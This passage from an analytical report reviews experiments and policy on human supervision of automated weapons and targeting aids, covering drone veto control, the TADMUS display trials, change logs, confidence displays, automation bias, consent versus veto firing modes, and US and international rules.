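Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared four levels of automation more formally. Twelve people each supervised four simulated armed drones through two 30-minute sessions with 19 targets. During a session, 7 or 13 events forced them to change the plan, for example because a new target appeared or a drone had to return to base. Each person used only one level of automation:

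| Level | What the software did |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Listed arrival times and deadlines in a table |
| Passive | Showed the same information on a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also marked busy periods ahead and recommended postponing particular targets |
| Super active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired automatically unless the person objected |

People performed worst at the active level. Its recommendations were imperfect, because postponing a target always removed the conflict in question but sometimes created another. But the researchers thought people did poorly because seeing predicted busy periods had tempted them to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once, which overwhelmed them. They did not attribute the poor results to people accepting bad advice.

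The super active level, a form of veto control, did best on several measures. A box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing so that the person could stop the action. The software checked whether the drone was at its target and within the permitted time, but the person still had to judge whether the strike was appropriate. But people at this level destroyed more friendly targets than those at the other levels. Mitchell and colleagues count these as errors of commission, although under veto control a person could make one by doing nothing.

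The super active level scored highest even though the performance score included a large penalty for destroying the wrong target. Its on-time strikes on correct targets apparently added more to the score than its mistakes subtracted. A commander who thought one friendly death outweighed many missed deadlines could prefer a different level based on the same results.

Only three people used each level of automation, so the differences between levels are uncertain. The overall effect of automation on the score was not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.076). Super active scored significantly higher than active only in the busier session, and did not differ significantly from the two simpler levels. One inattentive person could account for much of the difference in wrong strikes. The experiment is a reason to worry about automatic firing, but it is too small to estimate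 how often a supervisor would let a wrong strike through.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

A common way to estimate the limit compares how long a vehicle can be left alone with how long it needs the supervisor's attention:

number of vehicles = 1 + time alone / attention time.

Suppose a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. One person could in principle supervise 1 + 9/1, or ten, drones by visiting each in turn, provided she always turns to a drone as soon as it needs her. In practice, a drone may have to wait because she is busy with another or has not noticed the problem. If each drone waits two minutes, adding that wait to the attention time lowers the estimate to 1 + 9/3, or four.

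In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that their estimates of how many vehicles one person can control fell by up to 67% when they included waiting time. The main cause of delay was loss of situation awareness. Even under veto control, where the software did most of the routine work, the estimate fell by 36%. Automatic firing removes the wait for someone to press a button, but a drone with an outdated plan still waits until someone notices the problem.

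Loss of awareness is hard to measure, however. In the 2005 experiment, the researchers counted a delay as loss of awareness if the person was neither working on that drone nor finishing a task on another one first. This could include delays with other causes, such as deliberately leaving an unimportant problem for later. If the 2008 estimates used the same definition, they may exaggerate how much delay better awareness could prevent.

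Later experiments found very different limits on how many drones one person could supervise, mainly because the supervisors had different jobs. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could efficiently monitor the technical health of up to 15 drones, with suitable automation and displays. That job did not include managing the drones' missions or sensors, which the researchers tested separately. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, operators also analysed sensor data and gave drones new tasks. They managed fairly well with three drones but had more difficulty with more than six.

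The researchers in the second study thought interactions between drones made large groups especially hard to supervise. Three drones form three pairs that could interfere with each other, six form 15, and 16 form 120. So their software grouped drones into teams, which let an operator direct a team instead of each member. This reduces the number of decisions, but an instruction to the wrong team would misdirect several drones at once.

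Another way to control workload is to let supervisors decide how often they consider a new plan. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let operators adjust how often the software prompted them to consider a new plan, and most adjusted it. Fewer prompts leave more time to examine each plan, but a supervisor who spaces them too far apart might learn of a better option too late.

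In many newer experiments, people judge a plan for several vehicles rather than make one. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, found that participants responded to the software's proposals in about a third of its studies. In one study, participants compared two plans by travel time, search time and fuel, and checked them against a list of criteria. This tests whether people notice that a plan breaks a stated rule, but not whether they would remember an unlisted fact, such as the friendly aircraft near missile A's original target.

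### From the simulator to operations

The Tomahawk simulation was partly realistic, since its participants were Navy personnel and used a form of communication they knew from their ships. But none of them could have had years of practice at retargeting missiles, because the job was new. Experienced controllers might manage more than 12 missiles, or they might become careless after many uneventful flights. The drone experiment was less like real operations. None of its participants had flown a military drone, and they had at most two hours of training before their practice and test performance met the required standard.

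The simulations also presented a new target every two or four minutes, which keeps a person alert. A real controller might watch missiles for an hour before anything changes. The simulations are therefore more relevant to overload than to the boredom that Patriot crews faced.

In 2015, the Navy and Raytheon, the Tomahawk's manufacturer, tested retargeting with a real missile. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (2015) reports that the missile, launched from the destroyer USS Gridley, took a reconnaissance photo and then followed an order to change targets. According to I-Connect007's *US Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Tomahawk Block IV Cruise Missile*, the other missiles in the salvo were simulated, and controllers at several headquarters directed them. The test is good evidence that the equipment can redirect a missile, but little evidence of how often controllers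 choose the wrong one, because a manufacturer plans a demonstration to succeed. Several people also shared the work, so the Navy may be able to avoid the limit of 12 to 16 missiles by adding controllers, provided they do not divert missiles their colleagues need.

In the simulations, the experimenters also controlled the errors in the supervisors' target list. In real operations, the new target may itself be misidentified, as the school at Minab was, so a controller could choose the ideal missile by fuel, warhead and arrival time and still send it to the wrong place.

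## Design measures and the evidence for them

A controller may pick the best missile for a mislabelled target, so controllers need help noticing wrong labels. After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the US Navy built and tested a display meant to provide that help. In a simulator, it helped experienced officers spot dangerous aircraft sooner and defend against them in time, but the researchers did not report whether it reduced mistaken shootings. The evidence for most other remedies comes from accidents or from experiments on simpler tasks.

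The measures address different misreadings, so a measure that might have saved one aircraft would have done nothing for another.

| Measure | Misreading it should prevent | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trends beside current values | Believing that a climbing aircraft is descending | Vincennes |
| Stable track labels | Attributing one aircraft's data to another | Vincennes |
| Prominent mode changes | Acting on a wrong belief about the mode | Strasbourg, Royal Majesty, McCain |
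| Sensor-health status | Treating silence as evidence when the equipment is faulty | Gettysburg |
| Age and origin of evidence | Taking an old record as current, or copies as separate evidence | Minab |
| Stated confidence | Believing a label more, or less, than it deserves | Tornado |
| Required independent check | Trusting two sources that share a fault | Royal Majesty |
| Hold-fire control at every station | Carrying on after someone has noticed the mistake | Gettysburg |

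### How experienced officers did without help

The Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme responded to two opposite errors. In 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark judged an approaching Iraqi jet harmless, and its missiles killed dozens of his crew. A year later, the captain of the Vincennes mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat. A display that only made officers slower to fire would have reduced errors like the one on the Vincennes but increased errors like the one on the Stark.

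Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, describe how officers performed with ordinary displays. They studied six pairs, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons for the captain. Other Navy personnel played the rest of the team. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 important contacts among many unimportant ones.

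The officers took only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. They made an average of 14 serious errors (range 9 to 22), apparently per scenario. Most were omissions, such as taking no defensive action when an aircraft had come close enough to launch a weapon.

Many errors came from the limits of memory. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a contact whatever they learned later. The crew of the Vincennes probably made similar mistakes in battle. Experienced officers also made them in a simulator, where no lives were at risk, which suggests that fear is not needed to explain them.

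### A display that remembers

The TADMUS display plotted a contact's past height and distance on a graph, so officers did not have to remember earlier readings and a descent appeared as a falling line. It also drew the ranges of the contact's likely weapons and the ship's own.

Another part of the screen, which Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, helped officers act on time. A row of bars showed the earliest and latest useful moment for each action the rules required, with a pointer for the contact's current position. A separate panel listed the evidence for and against the contact being a threat, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept either conclusion. For example, if calling it a threat meant assuming it carried a weapon, the officer might send a friendly aircraft to look.

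Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with the new display and two without, in varied order, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts and little time.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the new display |
| --- | --- |
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through | Significantly more |
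| Critical contacts identified late | No clear difference |
| Timely defence against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings and radar lock-ons | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Questions about height, speed, identity and radar signals | Fewer |
| Questions about where a contact was on the map | No difference |

The last two rows are good evidence that the display itself caused the difference. The officers asked fewer questions about the information it showed, but just as many about locations, which it did not help them find. Enthusiasm for new equipment would probably have reduced both kinds of question.

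The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. For the drop in spoken exchanges, Morrison and colleagues report a t-value of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 paired observations from eight teams, and observations from the same team are not independent. With one observation per team, the same t-value would give a p-value of about 0.07 instead of just under 0.05.

The researchers also tested the display only as a whole, so nobody can tell which part helped. The version they tested plotted past heights, but it may not have had the arrow for "climbing" or "descending", which appears in their description of a later version.

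More importantly, the trial did not show whether the new display would prevent mistaken attacks like the one by the Vincennes. Officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but this was their opinion, and they spent most of their time looking at other parts of the screen. The trial was also probably too small to measure mistaken attacks. In the earlier experiment, officers wrongly engaged aircraft twice in 24 runs. At that rate, the 16 runs without the new display would have produced one or two wrong engagements, too few to show an improvement.

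In a later experiment, described in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and about five and a half hours of training with eight that had neither. By June 1999, four teams had taken part. The design could show whether the combination worked, but it could not separate the effect of the display from that of the training.

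### Changes that nobody sees

A graph of one contact's history does not help an officer who is looking at another contact when something changes. St. John and Smallman (2006) summarise their experiments with simulated air-defence screens in *Getting Back Up to Speed*. Without help, people missed up to 48% of the significant changes during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. They missed 30% even when they watched the screen throughout.

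St. John and Smallman designed CHEX, a table beside the map that logs each change with its time and the aircraft's number. When the user selects an entry, a circle appears around that aircraft on the map. People took 29% longer to find critical changes with an alternative that circled every changed aircraft at once. Those circles cluttered the map and did not show which change mattered most or happened first.

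St. John, Smallman and Manes, in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, also tested an instant replay of the missed period. Many users liked the idea, but they did worse with it than with no tool. They still had to spot the changes themselves, and they missed live events while watching the replay.

These results come from laboratory tasks, and the experimenters had designed the tool that performed best. The change log is still one of the more promising measures because it could also record changes in the equipment, although the experimenters did not test a log of that kind. A new watch on the Gettysburg might have read in such a log that the ship had lost IFF replies at 21:40 and again at 22:15. The Royal Majesty's officers might have found an entry from the first afternoon recording the loss of satellite signals.

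A log can also become too long to read. If 40 aircraft each change course or speed every two minutes, the log gains an entry every three seconds. A filter that keeps one change in ten reduces this to one entry every 30 seconds, but it may discard an important change.

Designers can instead make unimportant contacts less visible. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St. John, Smallman and colleagues tested, with 27 experienced US Navy users, software that dimmed the symbols of less threatening aircraft. They report that performance improved substantially. But if the software gives a real attacker a low threat score, the attacker becomes harder to see, and the officer is more likely to miss it (an omission error). Dimming is still safer than removing the symbol.

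*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes a distinction between compliance, responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance, assuming that all is well when it is silent. A more sensitive alarm catches more events, but its false alarms make people less likely to respond. A less sensitive alarm is more believable when it sounds, but its silence is weaker evidence that all is well. Colcombe found, in a doctoral dissertation on conflict alerts, that aids with more false alarms also made people worse at a concurrent task. An officer who correctly rejects every false alarm may therefore still perform worse on other tasks.

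### Labels, modes and equipment status

On the Vincennes, a track number was reassigned to another aircraft. Software could keep showing the old number beside the new one for several minutes and prevent the old number from being reused during that time. Stable numbers are only part of the solution, though, because an officer can still remember one digit wrongly, as the confusion of tracks 7003 and 7033 shows. Officers in the TADMUS trial tended to refer to tracks more precisely when they used the new display, and their teams queried ambiguous orders slightly more often, though the increase in queries was not statistically significant.

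Mode displays have changed mainly in response to accidents. Airbus changed the A320's window to show vertical speed in full, and the Navy decided to fit mechanical throttles to its destroyers after the McCain collision. Both changes make the state of the equipment easier to see or feel, but such changes can reduce one kind of error without reducing others.

The value of a sensor-health light can be estimated from the invented Gettysburg example, in which nine friendly jets approach for every missile. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the IFF equipment is down, and that the ship has a status light that turns red for 80% of IFF faults and never turns red by mistake:

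| Status light | Chance that IFF is down | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None fitted | 10% | 48% |
| Green | 2% | 73% |
| Red | 100% | 10% |

Even an imperfect light helps a crew distinguish two situations that would otherwise look the same. But intermittent faults like the Gettysburg's are the hardest for a self-test to catch. If the light caught only 20% of faults, a green light would raise the estimate from 48% to only about 52%, and a crew that took green to mean "working" would be badly overconfident.

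Crews may also react poorly to a correct warning. In *Communication Interrupt Effects on Tactical Decisions*, Gwynne and Kelly report from fleet exercises that officers often delay decisions and ignore other sources that could help when information deteriorates. A status display should therefore also name the sources that still work, such as the radar aircraft or the carrier's list of jets in the air.

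The later TADMUS display showed the time since each alert rather than the clock time, because officers wanted to know how old the alert was. A targeting database could similarly show "use last confirmed 13 years ago" beside a building. The origin of evidence is harder to show briefly. One possibility is to group all items copied from the same record, so that three captions based on one database entry appear as one piece of evidence.

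The TADMUS and change-log experiments did not test stable track labels, mode alerts, sensor-health lights, labels for the source of evidence or a shared hold-fire control in combat-like conditions. Armed forces may have tested them in unpublished trials. The public evidence for these measures comes mainly from accidents, which can show that a crew lacked some information but not that the crew would have used it.

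### Confidence, explanations and committing first

A confidence figure can mislead if its meaning is unclear. A supervisor deciding whether to fire needs to know what share of flagged tracks are hostile (32% in the first invented example), not what share of hostile tracks the software flags (95%).

The most relevant test comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, studied 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its changing confidence in the current diagnosis. The second group stalled significantly less often and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working. The result is encouraging for military displays because the pilots were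 trained and had little time, but the study did not test situations in which an enemy tries to deceive.

Hutchins and colleagues cite a study by Tolcott and Marvin in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions made Army intelligence analysts less likely to favour evidence for what they already believed.

Better-calibrated trust does not always produce better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict others' incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence helped people judge when to rely on it, but their final predictions were no more accurate. Knowing that the AI's confidence is low helps only if the person has information that the AI lacks. A Patriot crew without a radio link to the rest of the force would often have had no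 such information.

Graded alarms, which distinguish a likely threat from a possible one, do not reliably solve the false-alarm problem either. In Colcombe's experiments, false alarms still harmed performance on the second task when the alarms were graded. Much of this research was also done under conditions far from combat. For example, Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009) tested 100 university students on a simple drone task in *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a method for testing displays of uncertainty with military target-recognition software in a battle simulation, which would be closer to the real task.

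Explanations have a mixed record. In the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, showing users evidence against a recommendation sometimes led them to consider the recommendation for longer and feel better informed, and sometimes only gave them more work. Descriptions of a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. This is a serious risk for a targeting system, because the software may be able to draft convincing reasons for wrong targets, such as a school, as well as for correct ones.

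The TADMUS list is meant to avoid this by showing evidence both for and against an assessment. But it can include only information the software has, so it would not have shown the airliner's late departure unless someone had entered it.

Another approach is to make the person decide before seeing the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared explanations with designs that forced people to think first, for example by making them choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

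The aircraft-identification experiment with West Point cadets also had everyone answer before seeing the advice. No comparison group saw the advice from the start, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first helped.

On a warship, the software would have to hide its label for several seconds, which could be dangerous if the contact were a missile. A simpler version, which is only a proposal, might ask an operator to enter one important fact, such as "climbing" or "descending", before the label appeared. This would take less time and direct attention to the right reading.

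### Eighty-six seconds

At 500 knots, a contact covers a nautical mile every 7.2 seconds. If a ship's crew begins to assess it at 20 miles and must fire by the time it is 8 miles away, they have 12 × 7.2, or about 86 seconds. The table gives invented times for one person doing each task in turn.

| Task | Ordinary display | With trend and sensor-health displays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Select the contact and read its data | 5 s | 5 s |
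| Establish whether it is climbing or descending | 15 s | 3 s |
| Find out whether IFF is working | 20 s | 2 s |
| Warn the contact and watch for a reply or a turn | 30 s | 30 s |
| Ask another ship what it sees | 25 s | 25 s |
| Decide, give the order and launch | 15 s | 15 s |
| Total | 110 s | 80 s |

Operators don't have enough time to complete the checks using the ordinary display, but with the better displays they can finish with six seconds to spare. Even then, a 40-second search of an airline schedule would take too long, and sending a fighter to look would take minutes. A prompt that hid the software's label for ten seconds would also take too long, unless the operator used that time to read the height and course.

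A second person helps almost as much as the new displays. If one operator calls the other ship while another warns the contact, the total time on the ordinary display falls from 110 seconds to 85. With a second person and the new displays, it falls to 55. But if two contacts approach at once, even this team may have to skip a check for one of them.

The independent check is worth the 25 seconds it takes only if the other ship's crew reach their own answer. A crew that has already seen "F-14" on the shared data link may repeat it. It is better to ask "What height do you have, and is it changing?", because they can answer that from their own radar.

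Some rules also reduce the time a crew has to act. In the scenarios Johnston and colleagues describe, the rules of engagement required a crew to verify that an aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In the Persian Gulf, an attacker might already be in range by then. If the contact in the example left that airspace at 14 miles, the crew would have 43 seconds before it reached eight miles. They need 45 seconds to warn it, watch for a response and launch.

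Starting earlier gains more time than any display. A crew that begins at 40 miles instead of 20 has another 144 seconds, or 230 in total. The Vincennes crew had about as long, 220 seconds according to Hutchins and colleagues, and still got the aircraft's altitude wrong. Checking it would have taken three seconds, but nobody was assigned to do it.

### Consent or veto when time runs out

If the supervisor is still unsure at eight miles, the engagement mode decides whether the ship fires. Firing by default, as under veto control, does less expected harm if

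p × harm of a missed attack > (1 − p) × harm of a wrongful shot,

where p is the probability that the contact is hostile, and the formula assumes that a shot always destroys its target. If both harms are equal, the default should be to fire only when p is above 50%.

In the first invented example, where the flag was right 32% of the time, consent control is better unless a missed attack does more than 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1, times as much harm as a wrongful shot. During a heavy attack, when the same flag was right 84% of the time, veto control is better unless a wrongful shot does more than about five times as much harm as a missed attack. The best mode therefore depends on what share of the aircraft are hostile as well as on how fast they are approaching.

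A commander could use veto control for missiles and consent control for aircraft, because missiles usually leave less time to respond. But this relies on the software to tell the two apart. The Tornado appeared on the Patriot crew's display as a missile, so this arrangement would have put it under veto control, the less protective mode. Changing modes as the threat changes also creates new chances for mode confusion, and commanders may forget to change back when an attack ends.

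The experimental evidence is limited. The drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues tested only three people at each level of automation. Those under veto control scored best but destroyed more friendly targets. Veto control also gives operators little time to think. Patriot crews had roughly 15 seconds in automatic mode. An operator with the better displays could complete the first three tasks in the table in ten seconds, but would not have time to contact anyone.

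The TADMUS trial offers some support for consent control with better displays. Officers with the new display took more of the necessary defensive actions on time, which partly answers one argument for veto control, that people approve shots too late. But the trial did not compare the two kinds of control, and its scenarios may have been slower than a mass missile attack.

### Stopping a shot from any station

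A hold-fire control would give a crew another chance to stop an engagement after deciding to fire. In the earlier TADMUS experiment, some officers failed to order "hold fire" even after a contact had turned away. On the Gettysburg, people did not hear calls to cease fire or ignored them. A control that blocked the launch at every console would not depend on anyone hearing the order on a busy circuit.

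Deciding who can use the hold button is difficult. If each of 20 stations wrongly pressed it once in 500 engagements, about 4% of engagements would be stopped by mistake. The hold could apply only to the selected track and expire after 20 seconds unless someone renewed it. A contact at 500 knots would cover almost three miles in that time, so a wrong hold could still let an attacker through. Restricting the button to a few senior officers would reduce false holds, but someone else may notice the mistake, like the strike group's legal officer who saw the friendly markings.

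A hold can prevent a launch but cannot stop a missile already in the air. If the weapon allows it, the same control should also let the operator abort the missile. The two actions should look different so that a hurried operator does not confuse them.

### What the rules require

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the system's status, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Training must cover what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

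These duties match several of the measures above. Status feedback could reasonably include the current mode and sensor health. The directive leaves open the choice between consent and veto control and sets no minimum time for a person to decide. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it is debatable how far its interface rules apply to software such as Maven, which helps people choose targets but does not fire at them. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as national policy.

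The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) applies to military AI more broadly but is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. These countries pledge to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limitations and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration also calls for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

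In the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, a provisional text from May 2025 would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The text is not binding until states adopt an agreement. The negotiating group works by consensus, so a few governments can block or weaken the wording. The group is due to report to its parent treaty's review conference in November 2026.

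All three documents let governments decide what counts as enough. A defence ministry could try to meet the training duties with a lecture on automation bias, although Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. A stricter rule would require crews to pass a test on the actual console, with a realistic time limit, by catching a specified share of planted errors without missing too many real attacks. Governments might object that publishing the results would reveal weaknesses to an enemy, but they could give the results to independent inspectors with security clearance instead.
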